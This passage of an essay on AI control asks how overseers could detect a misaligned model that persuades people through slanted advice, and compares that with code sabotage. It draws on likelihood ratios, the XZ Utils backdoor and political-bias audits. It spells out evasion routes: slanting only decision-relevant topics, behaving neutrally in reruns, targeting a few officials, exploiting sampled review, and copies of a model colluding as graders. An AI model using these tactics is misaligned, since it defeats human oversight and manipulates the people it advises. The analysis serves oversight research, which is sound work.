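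Most of the measured effect also fades. In the 2025 Science study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect on voters lasted more than a month. The longest follow-up was in the 2026 comparison with experts, where 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision.

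These figures suggest that the decay slows. If an effect lost 60% of its strength every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, whereas 14% of the AI effect remained at the longer follow-up. The comparison is rough because it combines different models and participants, but a small part of the change could be lasting.

A persuader can also renew an effect before it wears off. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that one attempt doesn't have to persuade people permanently if they come to trust the persuader above other sources and keep coming back. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of any accumulated effect survives until the next one. If the effects simply add up, she will eventually be about 17 points from her starting position after each conversation and about 7 just before the next. Whether they do add up is an open question that Hackenburg and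 colleagues list for future research. An assistant people use every day is far better placed to renew its influence than a canvasser who calls once.

### Two hundred thousand converts

If each conversation has a 1% chance of durably changing someone's mind, a campaign that needs 200,000 converts needs about 20 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, those would take 4.7 million hours of people's time. The 1% is an assumption that can't be replaced with a figure from the experiments, because an average shift of 1.9 points could mean that a few people changed their minds completely or that nearly everyone moved a little.

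Luck hardly matters at this scale, so the result depends almost entirely on the average effect of a conversation. If the conversations are independent, 95% of such campaigns will win between about 199,100 and 200,900 converts. A model whose conversations work only 0.9% of the time will finish near 180,000, with practically no chance of reaching its target. Luck matters much more when a model needs only one recruit. If it approaches 1,000 employees, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing, it has a 63% chance of recruiting at least one, leaving aside the risk that someone reports it. If it is a tenth less persuasive, the chance falls only to 59%.

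Luck can still affect the average. A scandal or a war may change how everyone responds to the same argument, and having more conversations won't even that out. An election can also make a mass campaign more like a contest for a single prize, because the winner takes office whatever the margin, and a narrow margin lowers the number of converts needed. Olejnik thinks AI may well decide close contests. The model still has to win those converts one at a time, without knowing in advance how many it needs.

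Catching the attack also achieves less in a mass persuasion campaign than it does with planted code. Overseers can find a planted flaw in time and lose nothing, but with a campaign they are more likely to limit a loss than to avoid it. If they stop the campaign after 10 million conversations, they prevent about half the conversions, but the 100,000 people already converted don't change back merely because it has ended. The loss grows with each month of delay.

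### Whether influence has to end in a visible act

Overseers may have another chance to catch a persuasion campaign at its end. Favourable opinions don't by themselves give a model computing power, money or authority. Somebody has to sign a contract, change a permission or pass a law before the influence fades. If this argument is right, even a diffuse campaign ends with a discrete event that overseers can date and examine. They could concentrate on important decisions instead of judging millions of conversations. This resembles Bianco's point that an intruder still has a lot to do after getting in.

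The argument is strong in the case of the recruited employee. Copying the weights to an outside server breaks the company's rules no matter who does it or why, and the company can watch for it.

The evidence is much weaker in the case of the official with the slanted adviser. After four hundred answers from the model, she signs an order that lets automated systems approve her department's payments. She has the authority to sign it, she publishes it, and she gives reasons that she sincerely believes. Overseers can examine every line of the order without finding anything the model did. Other officials will sign similar orders after honest advice, so the order isn't strong evidence that her advice was slanted. But if someone thinks the order needs explaining, overseers know whose conversations to review, and one official's conversations over a year are far easier to review than everybody's.

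When a campaign targets mass opinion, the visible act is an election result or a new law. That act is public, but it has millions of causes, and a vote counts the same whether a neighbour, a newspaper or a misaligned model persuaded the voter.

A persuasion campaign may also have no single decisive act. *Persuasion Tools*, an older and openly speculative essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats the date that matters as the point when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI, which may come before any AI takes over. It also raises the possibility that people lose their influence over the future gradually, over several years. A model could likewise make its gains gradually, getting a permission one month and a budget the next, each granted by a lawful human decision.

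Overseers still have a partial answer, because people can usually withdraw an order or repeal a law to take back what they have lawfully handed over. A model whose aims they would reject must therefore, at some stage, either do something its supporters never agreed to or stop them from changing their minds. Either would be an attempt in the ordinary sense, which overseers could catch. The exception is a lawful decision that nobody can reverse, such as a company's decision to publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

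Even where the answer holds, persuasion may have improved the model's odds by then. The model could have more authority to act, fewer sceptics watching it, and supporters ready to defend it. Suppose a model that once had a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being caught on each attempt now has a 2% chance of each. Its chance of succeeding before it is caught has risen from 9% to 50%. Every step in between may have been a decision somebody was entitled to make.

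## What counts as a catch in code sabotage and in persuasion

If somebody reviews the official's four hundred answers and finds that they favour automation, her department has a reason to distrust the adviser, but it hasn't yet caught the adviser doing anything wrong.

Redwood Research counts a catch only when overseers find inputs on which they can demonstrate that the model takes catastrophic actions, and does so far more often than they would expect from a model that wasn't purposefully looking for chances to. If a model leaves a security flaw in 3% of the programs it writes, that isn't evidence of bad aims when careless but well-meaning models do so just as often.

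Some discoveries would make a developer more suspicious without meeting this definition. Psychological experiments on the model might hint at bad intentions but wouldn't reveal a harmful action. Overseers might also find a string of random text that makes the model behave terribly, but it would be unclear whether they had exposed a plan or tricked the model into having one.

The overseers also have to be very confident, for three reasons. A developer may respond to a catch by shutting the model down, which would be impractical if mistaken catches were common. It may want to show the evidence to outsiders, so the evidence has to be valid. It may also experiment on the caught model, and the results would mean little if the model had done nothing wrong. Redwood Research therefore imagines small investigations leading to a huge one. Even then, overseers would know only that the act was deliberate.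 The model might have had a motive other than scheming, though Redwood Research finds the other plausible motives worrying too.

This definition works better for a model that breaks into a server than for one that gives advice, because no single briefing is catastrophic. Redwood Research concedes that the intent behind small acts may be visible only when the acts are viewed together. In a later piece, it says such patterns are generally much more confusing to reason about than single attacks.

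### From 10% suspicion to 99%

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the model is misaligned than if it is not. It shows how far the evidence should change an overseer's mind.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is misaligned. Out of 100,000 such models, 10,000 would be misaligned and 90,000 would not. If one in ten misaligned models plants a flaw and then uses it to break in, and only one in 10,000 of the others ever does anything that looks the same, then 1,000 misaligned models and nine others will show this behavior. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, and a developer who sees the behavior should be about 99% sure that its model is misaligned.

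Now suppose the developer sees a one-sided briefing instead. Misaligned models write one 55% of the time, and other models 50% of the time, because honest briefings often lean one way too. Of the 50,500 models that write a one-sided briefing, 5,500 are misaligned. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the probability that the model is misaligned rises from 10% to about 11%.

These percentages are assumptions, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values. In the example, misaligned models write one-sided briefings much more often than they break into servers. A break-in is better evidence of misalignment because other models almost never break in.

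Overseers can combine several pieces of evidence by working in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If the pieces are independent, their ratios multiply. Reaching 99% requires odds of 99 to 1, so the combined ratio must be at least 99 × 9, or 891. Since 1.1^71 is about 869 and 1.1^72 is about 956, it takes 72 one-sided briefings to give roughly the same confidence as one planted flaw with its exploitation.

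Balanced briefings count in the model's favour, so 72 one-sided briefings are enough only if there are no balanced ones among them. On the same figures, each balanced briefing has a ratio of 45% to 50%, or 0.9, which slightly more than cancels a one-sided briefing. If a misaligned model writes one-sided briefings only 55% of the time, it would typically take about 1,360 briefings to reach 99%, or more than three years for an adviser that answers four hundred questions a year.

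### Why seventy-two briefings are not independent

The larger problem is that the briefings are not independent, because an innocent cause that makes one lean will probably make the next one lean too. The model's training data may have contained more articles for automation than against it. The department may have told the model to look for savings. The official may keep asking how to automate a task and never whether to. The evidence might also favour automation, in which case an honest adviser should usually say so.

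Suppose that 5% of well-meaning models have an innocent bias that makes all their briefings one-sided, that the rest produce one-sided briefings half the time, and that a misaligned model makes every briefing one-sided. Ten one-sided briefings in a row then raise suspicion from 10% to about 69%, because a model with no bias would hardly ever produce such a run. The next ten add almost nothing, because the only explanations left are misalignment and innocent bias, and both predict more one-sided briefings. The combined ratio can't go above 20 however many briefings the overseers read, so suspicion stays at about 69%.

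To reach 99% by counting briefings, overseers would have to know that fewer than about one well-meaning model in 900 has such a bias. That seems very hard to establish for any contested subject. Statistical tests on large samples of conversations can detect a slant, but they don't by themselves show its cause.

A pattern that innocent bias doesn't predict would be more promising evidence. If the adviser leaned towards automation only when the person asking had the authority to hand over control, training data would be a poor explanation, because it should also affect the answers given to a curious student. Such a pattern would also come closer to Redwood Research's definition, which requires the model to be looking for opportunities.

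### Comparing a planted flaw with a slanted briefing

Version control normally records who changed each line of code and when, so an engineer can return to a suspicious routine months later and find it exactly as the model wrote it. Transcripts of an AI adviser's conversations may also be kept, but they don't show what the official came to believe, and she may not remember which answer convinced her.

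Engineers also agree that a login routine should let in people with the right credentials and nobody else. There is no comparable rule for how much space a briefing should give to an unfavourable study, and two honest experts could easily write briefings that lean in opposite directions. People agree on narrower matters, such as whether a quotation is accurate, but a carefully slanted briefing would pass all of those checks.

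Most security flaws are mistakes, so a planted one can pass for an accident at first, and a study missing from a briefing looks like an oversight, much as a missing test does in code. But a planted flaw is useless to the model until it or another copy exploits it, which a merely careless programmer would have no reason to do. A slanted briefing needs no second step, because the official acts on it herself.

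Rerunning the case can help overseers separate intention from accident. They can put a caught model into slightly altered versions of the same situation and see whether it tries again, which Redwood Research calls "proliferation". To avoid being caught again, the model would have to recognize the altered versions and behave well in them, but it would be hard to do that while still joining in real attempts that closely resemble them. Reruns are easier for persuasion, because asking a question again takes much less work than restaging a break-in. But overseers can't rerun the official's whole year, in which each question may have depended on earlier answers. A rerun may also show only that the lean is consistent, which would be true of an innocent bias too.

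False alarms also do less harm with code, at least in the early stages. If engineers investigate a flaw that turns out to be an honest mistake, they have still found something that needed fixing. If overseers wrongly conclude that an adviser is slanting its answers, they may train it to give weak arguments the same space as strong ones. Anyone who dislikes the adviser's conclusions could also use the false alarm to discredit them. In the example above, half the briefings from well-meaning models are one-sided, so false alarms would be very common if overseers treated every one-sided briefing as suspicious.

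In either case, a developer that accuses its model of deliberate sabotage may have to stop using it, so a catch needs strong evidence. A developer that shut down its model at 11% suspicion would be wrong 89% of the time. A briefing falls much further short of the required evidence than a flaw that the model has gone on to exploit.

### Deniable code and undeniable lies

The examples compared so far were an unusually incriminating piece of code and an unusually innocent piece of persuasion. Code can be much harder to interpret than that. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on a meeting of industry practitioners about software security, notes that honest bugs and malicious changes can cause the same problems, so they are challenging to tell apart. One participant therefore treated every change as possibly malicious, and others agreed. This may keep bad code out without anyone judging intent,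 but an overseer who blocks a change without asking why it was there produces only a silent failure.

A model could also sabotage code without exploiting a flaw. In Redwood Research's example, a model repeatedly makes choices that leave software a little more likely to have vulnerabilities. No single choice is strong evidence of sabotage, and an innocent habit could explain the pattern, just as it could explain a slant.

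Persuasion can involve acts that are very hard to excuse as mistakes. In the story of the politician and his adviser, an AI fabricates a think-tank report. Language models sometimes invent facts and references by mistake, so a single false citation is weaker evidence against a model than against a person. But it is hard to see how a model could accidentally write a whole report, attribute it to a think tank that never produced it, and place it where a particular politician would find it.

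Some illustrative ratios show how the two kinds of act overlap. Each row starts from 10% suspicion:

| What the overseers find | Assumed likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sided briefing | 1.1 | 11% |
| A security flaw, with no sign that anyone used it | 2 | 18% |
| A forged report, planted for one reader | 200 | 96% |
| A planted flaw and its exploitation | 1,000 | 99% |

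So a persuader that forges documents runs much the same risk of being caught as a saboteur, and a saboteur that only writes slightly worse code is almost as safe as a persuader that only selects evidence. They still differ in how much they can achieve with deniable acts alone. Taking control of a server usually requires a break-in at some point, whereas a year of selective briefings may be enough to change an official's mind.

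### The XZ Utils backdoor

The campaign against XZ Utils, which ran from 2021 to 2024, included both code sabotage and persuasion. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many Linux systems depend on, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). More followed, and they still look fine in retrospect.

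In April 2022 a newcomer called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work. Another newcomer, Dennis Ens, joined in that May. On 7 June Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. On 21 June Ens said he was sorry to hear it and asked why Collin didn't hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

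By 30 December 2022 Tan could add code to the project directly. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, while *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates it to 18 March 2023. Much of Tan's work in those years was routine. Przymus and Durieux found more documentation and translation than program code, and Tan also reviewed other people's changes, answered questions and announced new versions.

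On 24 February 2024 Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. On affected systems, it let an attacker with the right secret key run commands on a server without logging in. When some users soon ran into errors, Tan offered an explanation and a supposed fix, and published version 5.6.1 on 9 March with an updated backdoor.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who wasn't a security researcher, found the backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that over several weeks he had noticed some of the errors and seen remote logins using a lot of processor time on a test version of Debian. A rejected login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He first suspected somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself. He told Debian privately on 28 March and warned the public the next day.

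That was 33 days after the release. Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious change to 22 January, which would make the gap 66 days, while *Timeline of the xz open source attack* puts it on 23 February. The catch came nearly two and a half years after Tan's first contribution. According to Freund, few Linux distributions had adopted the bad versions, and most of those had put them only in pre-release editions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

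Freund also had to consider whether Tan was guilty or someone had taken over Tan's computer. He thought a takeover was less likely, because Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on various mailing lists. This reasoning is like a likelihood ratio, because an innocent programmer might unknowingly publish malicious code from a compromised machine, but would be much less likely to keep giving false explanations for the errors it caused.

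After the discovery, GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended Collin's account along with Tan's, then reinstated Collin's on 2 April. Collin, whose GitHub username is Larhzu, confirmed that Tan had created and signed both bad releases. According to *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), clean versions followed on 29 May. In the meantime, Collin had to review nearly three years of Tan's changes, of which Przymus and Durieux report that only eight were malicious.

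### Could anyone have caught Jia Tan earlier?

As far as the published accounts show, nobody raised an alarm during the two years of trust-building. Przymus and Durieux think Tan's conduct was often indistinguishable from that of an enthusiastic, skilled volunteer. Parts of it are still ambiguous. In November 2021, Tan replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one. A news report included in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) calls the change suspicious in retrospect but says no one noticed at the time. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), written soon after the discovery, leaves open whether the change was connected to the attack. In June 2023, a contributor called Hans Jansen supplied a feature that the backdoor later relied on, and Przymus and Durieux can't say whether he was an accomplice.

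*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) finds that Tan's changes were unusually large compared with Collin's, and suggests that the people who pressed Collin stood out because they favoured Tan while contributing little themselves. This supports Redwood Research's hope that many small acts can look deliberate when taken together, although a pattern is much easier to find when the culprit is already known.

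In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) searched the records of XZ Utils and 19 similar projects for people who had started approving their own changes, without review, within two years of joining. After she excluded longer-standing contributors, the search picked out four of 1,996 users. One was Tan, and the other three appeared to be false alarms. One of them had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer in person. Nealon advises anyone who follows up such signals not to presume malice.

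The search wrongly picked out three of the 1,995 other users, a false alarm rate of 0.15%. If it were certain to pick out an attacker, its likelihood ratio would be about 665, not far below the 1,000 assumed for the planted flaw. That estimate is generous, since Nealon designed the search around the one attacker she knew about. But the chance that a volunteer is an attacker is much lower than the 10% in the earlier example. If it is one in 10,000, a person the search picks out has only about a 6% chance of being an attacker. That is enough to justify a closer look at their code, but far too little to count as a catch.

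### How much one lucky discovery shows

Przymus and Durieux describe the discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor as lucky and note that they studied a single case, so it is limited evidence that overseers catch sabotage in weeks but miss persuasion for years. The backdoor happened to slow down logins by half a second, and a better-made one might not have. By the time it was discovered, it had already got past Collin and into test versions of Debian and Fedora, and Tan had explained away the first errors.

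The case also doesn't show how often people catch such attacks. If nine similar backdoors remain undiscovered, people have caught only one in ten. Nobody can count the trust-building campaigns that never led to malicious code either, because they would look like ordinary volunteering.

XZ Utils better supports a narrower claim, that once somebody notices the evidence, it is stronger for code sabotage than for persuasion. Debian withdrew the bad version on the same day that Freund reported it. He had found code that could have no legitimate purpose, and other people could examine it for themselves. The emails to Collin had been public for almost two years by then. Yet even after the discovery, *Timeline of the xz open source attack* says only that Kumar and Ens were probably fakes, because many of the pressuring email addresses never appeared anywhere else and the pressure stopped once it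 had worked. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) reports that the person behind Jia Tan was still unidentified in July 2026.

The backdoor also led people to reread the emails. Without it, Kumar and Ens would still have seemed like two impatient users, and Collin would have had no reason to review Tan's three years of useful contributions. Tan needed the backdoor because Collin's trust alone gave no access to anyone's server. The official's adviser might need only persuasion, if the orders she signs are already what it wanted.

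## Detecting a slant across many conversations

One slanted briefing is weak evidence, but overseers with records of many conversations can count how often the model's answers favour one side. The smaller the slant, the more conversations they need to detect it.

Suppose overseers sort conversations about automation by whether the model's answer leans for or against it, and know that a neutral adviser would lean each way half the time. Out of 325 conversations, a neutral adviser should lean for automation in about 163, give or take about nine by luck. If the overseers raise an alarm at 184 or more, a neutral adviser will set it off about 1% of the time. A model that leans for automation 60% of the time should do so in about 195 conversations, and will set off the alarm about 90% of the time. So 325 conversations are roughly enough to find a slant of ten percentage points.

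The general formula is:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of conversations, and δ is the slant, the gap between the model's share of favourable answers and the neutral share. The variance of a single score, σ², measures how much it varies by chance, and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a score with two equally likely values. The term z_α sets how far above the neutral share the model's share must be before overseers raise an alarm, and is 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate. The term z_β adds a margin so that a real slant usually crosses that threshold, and is 1.28 for a 90% chance of crossing it, known as 90% power.

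With these values, n is about 3.25/δ². Because δ is squared, a slant one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many conversations to find. Detecting a shift of ten percentage points takes about 325 conversations, one point takes 32,500, and a tenth of a point takes 3.25 million.

### Why scale helps the overseer

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest slant that overseers will probably find in n conversations, which is about 1.8/√n. Multiplying this by n gives the number of conversations the model can shift, meaning those that lean for automation only because of the slant, before detection becomes likely. That number is 1.8√n, so it grows only with the square root of n:

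| Conversations, all reviewed | Slant overseers will probably find | Conversations shifted by then |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9 points | 36 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 180 |
| 1 million | 0.18 points | 1,800 |
| 100 million | 0.018 points | 18,000 |

A model that talks to a hundred times as many people can shift only ten times as many conversations at the same risk of detection. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) describes a similar law for hiding messages in files, under which the number of symbols someone can safely alter grows with the square root of the file's length.

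The mass campaign for 200,000 converts needed about 20 million persuasive conversations. To hide them among honest ones, the model would need about 120 trillion conversations on the subject, which would take more than three thousand years at a hundred million a day.

But the overseers have to review every conversation. If they review only a random 32,500, the model can shift almost 1% of its conversations without much risk, and two billion conversations are enough for the same campaign. If the sample size is fixed, the number of conversations the model can safely shift grows in proportion to its audience.

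Bejtlich's expectation that a bigger intrusion is easier to notice can therefore hold for persuasion too, even though each person sees only their own conversation. It holds for an overseer who has records of the conversations and measures the right thing, but these conditions are hard to meet.

### Nobody knows the neutral answer to a tenth of a point

The calculation assumed that a neutral adviser would favour automation exactly half the time. If the true figure is 51%, overseers who test a million conversations against 50% are almost certain to raise a false alarm. If they ignore differences of up to one percentage point to avoid this, a model can shift up to 10,000 conversations in a million, or a million in 100 million. The number it can shift now grows in proportion to the total rather than its square root, because more conversations reduce random error but don't correct a mistaken baseline.

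The uncertainty in real measurements is far larger than one point. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six leading models and varied only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 questions that sharply divide the American parties. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%.

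A question that doesn't identify the asker may not be a neutral starting point either. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave no identity and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. Most guessed that the asker was a researcher or pollster. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's report about its own reasoning is weak evidence of what produced an answer, but the evidence that the answers changed doesn't depend on these reports.

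The measured slant also depends on other details of the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave a standard political questionnaire to eight models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and similar choices. Most models scored left of centre and libertarian on average, but the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format all significantly affected their scores.

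Overseers could look for a baseline outside the model. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes that models predict with real parliamentary votes. This shows which parties a model resembles, but someone still has to decide which party, or mixture of parties, is neutral. Overseers could also use readers' impressions. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Agreement between opponents is some evidence of a slant, but readers have trouble noticing when an answer leaves out a relevant study.

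The easiest baseline to obtain is an earlier version of the same model. Overseers must then estimate how often each version favours automation, so they need about 650 conversations from each to find a ten-point difference and 65,000 from each to find a one-point difference. This comparison detects only changes, so it misses any slant towards automation that both versions share equally.

### Choosing what to test

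A model needs to slant only the answers that affect its goal. Suppose it favours automation by ten points, but only in the 1% of conversations where somebody asks about handing authority to automated systems. The slant averages a tenth of a point across all conversations, so overseers who measure that average need 3.25 million conversations to detect it. Overseers who know the topic need to search only 32,500, a hundredth as many, to find 325 relevant conversations, which are enough to detect the ten-point slant.

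If they don't know the topic, they can test many. With a thousand topics and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, a perfectly neutral model would set off about ten false alarms. The usual remedy is to divide the 1% among the tests, giving each a rate of 0.001%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 1%. This raises z_α from 2.33 to 4.26, so finding a ten-point slant on one topic takes about 770 conversations instead of 325. Even with a million topics, each would need less than four times as many conversations as if it were the only one tested.

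Correcting for many tests therefore reduces sensitivity much less than dividing the conversations among them. If a million conversations are spread evenly over a thousand topics, each topic gets a thousand, and the smallest slant overseers will probably find on one topic is nearly nine points. A single test on the whole million could find a slant of 0.18 points. Overseers also have to choose the topics, and they might list "automation" when the model's answers are actually slanted to make officials slightly less interested in outside audits.

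### Testing the product that people use

An outside researcher usually can't read other people's conversations, so most audits send a model new questions through its API, the interface programmers use to build it into their products. The answers may differ from what ordinary users see. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test by the research studio Convovo covering nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms. When instructed through the API to name one candidate, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of both chatbots at first declined to answer the same question, although Convovo's director, Tapan Parikh, said simple prompts could get past these refusals.

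A sample of 500 races is large enough to easily detect a ten-point departure from an even split, so luck doesn't explain these figures. But a forced choice can produce nearly unanimous answers from a faint preference, so a figure of 97% doesn't mean that a conversation about childcare costs is anywhere near that one-sided.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. In the last days before the midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the user's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours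 the Republican side) without being told which had used memory. Asking twice in each setting let the researchers allow for ordinary variation between answers.

Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers in the same setting differed from each other, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. With memory, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote recommended a candidate outright. The rest of the difference seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone. The official's adviser has the same kind of slant, but towards a fixed conclusion rather than the user's politics.

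The researchers repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between answers with and without memory. The pull towards the user's party fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .07). Recommendations of a candidate rose to 34 of 616 answers, split equally between memory on and memory off. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT reacted to the end of the election or to questions phrased in the past tense. Either way, the earlier audit would have been a poor guide to ChatGPT's behaviour a week or two later.

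These results are preliminary, but if a pull of 0.08 standard deviations produces a p-value of .07, an audit of this size can detect a pull of about 0.16 standard deviations with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate. Because the audit compares answers with memory on and off, it misses any slant present in both. On one set of news questions, the answers averaged 0.93 points towards the Democratic side before the election and 0.92 after it. The comparison can't show how much of that is slant and how much is due to the news.

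The company that runs the model could check for a slant on a far larger scale because it already has the conversations. But companies delete records, and users have good reasons to want them to.

### Twelve officials in a million conversations

Suppose the model tries to influence only twelve officials. Each asks it four hundred questions in a year, and it slants its answers by ten points, which shifts 480 of the 4,800. If overseers pool these answers with the rest of a million conversations and weight every answer equally, 480 is far below the 1,800 shifted answers at which they would probably notice. They would have about a 9% chance of raising an alarm.

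Overseers would do much better if they knew which twelve officials to examine. They could then find a slant of 2.6 points in 4,800 answers, if the answers were independent. But answers to the same official tend to be similar, because she keeps returning to the same projects and the model's memory includes her preferences. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 400 answers per person, even a correlation of 0.05 makes the 4,800 answers equivalent to about 230 independent ones, and the smallest slant overseers would probably find rises to about 12 points. Most of the questions will also be unrelated to handing over authority.

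Overseers could instead count the officials' decisions, but there are only twelve. If an honestly advised official would approve automation half the time, ten or more approvals would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Overseers who accept a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore need at least eleven approvals to raise an alarm. A model that raised each official's chance of approving from 50% to 75% would get nine approvals on average, and would reach eleven only about 16% of the time.

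Overseers can enlarge the sample by asking the model the officials' questions again, thousands of times if necessary. This solves the problem of luck if the model answers the reruns as it answered the officials. But a model that slants its answers only for real officials would look neutral in the reruns, however many there were.

### What the developers' own audits could have found

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. One kind, asymmetric coverage, is stressing one legitimate view and omitting others, so the test covered the sort of omission the official's adviser relies on. The worst average scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the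 GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

This kind of score measures how biased an answer is, regardless of which side it favours. To look for a campaign, OpenAI would also have to score the direction of the bias. Even then, each topic has only five answers, and a neutral model would lean towards automation in all five about 3% of the time. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore miss a model that slanted all five answers on a single topic.

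OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations, whose size it doesn't give, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. As OpenAI points out, most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the percentage would be higher if it counted only political ones. If one response in a thousand touched on a contested question, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of those.

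A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported a test that uses pairs of requests for help with the same subject from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grader checks whether the model gives both the same depth and quality. This partly avoids the baseline problem, because each side is the standard for the other. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

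The test has an average of nine pairs per topic, so overseers could detect a slant on any one topic only if it were almost total. The test also covers only single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics. A model can write equally good essays for both sides when asked, then favour one side when somebody asks what to do. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

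The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises a later test in which The Washington Post asked six models political questions and counted how many answers gave only one side's arguments. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. The Post tested newer models than the companies did, but much of the gap between its results and theirs is probably because it measured what a model says when nobody asks for both sides. A campaign would work through answers like those, and we can learn little about them from the companies' scores.

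Another problem is the choice of grader. OpenAI graded its models with one of its own GPT-5 models, and Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model were slanting its answers on purpose, a copy of it might approve them, and a grader that unintentionally shared the slant wouldn't detect it. Anthropic checked a subsample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar test. This check makes collusion between copies of Claude less likely to go undetected, but models from two companies can still learn the same slant from similar training data.

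In the largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for potential disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs, such as the model confirming a delusion or making up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day.

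With this many conversations, a rise in severe cases from 0.076% to 0.084%, only about 120 extra cases, would probably be visible. But the severe category contains flagrant cases. Sharma and colleagues' scale puts "biased information" one level lower, and an accurate answer that leaves out a study might be rated lower still. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could easily miss a small, consistent lean. The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so it could not detect a pattern across one person's conversations over a year.

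This is roughly what each audit could have found with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic assume that they had scored which side each answer or pair favoured and knew that an even split was neutral:

| Audit | Cases | Smallest effect it would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 500 answers | A slant of 8 points running through every topic |
| Anthropic | 1,350 pairs | A slant of 5 points running through every topic |
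| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations | A rise in severe cases from 0.076% to 0.084% |
| CITP Blog | 167 users | A pull of 0.16 standard deviations towards the user's party |

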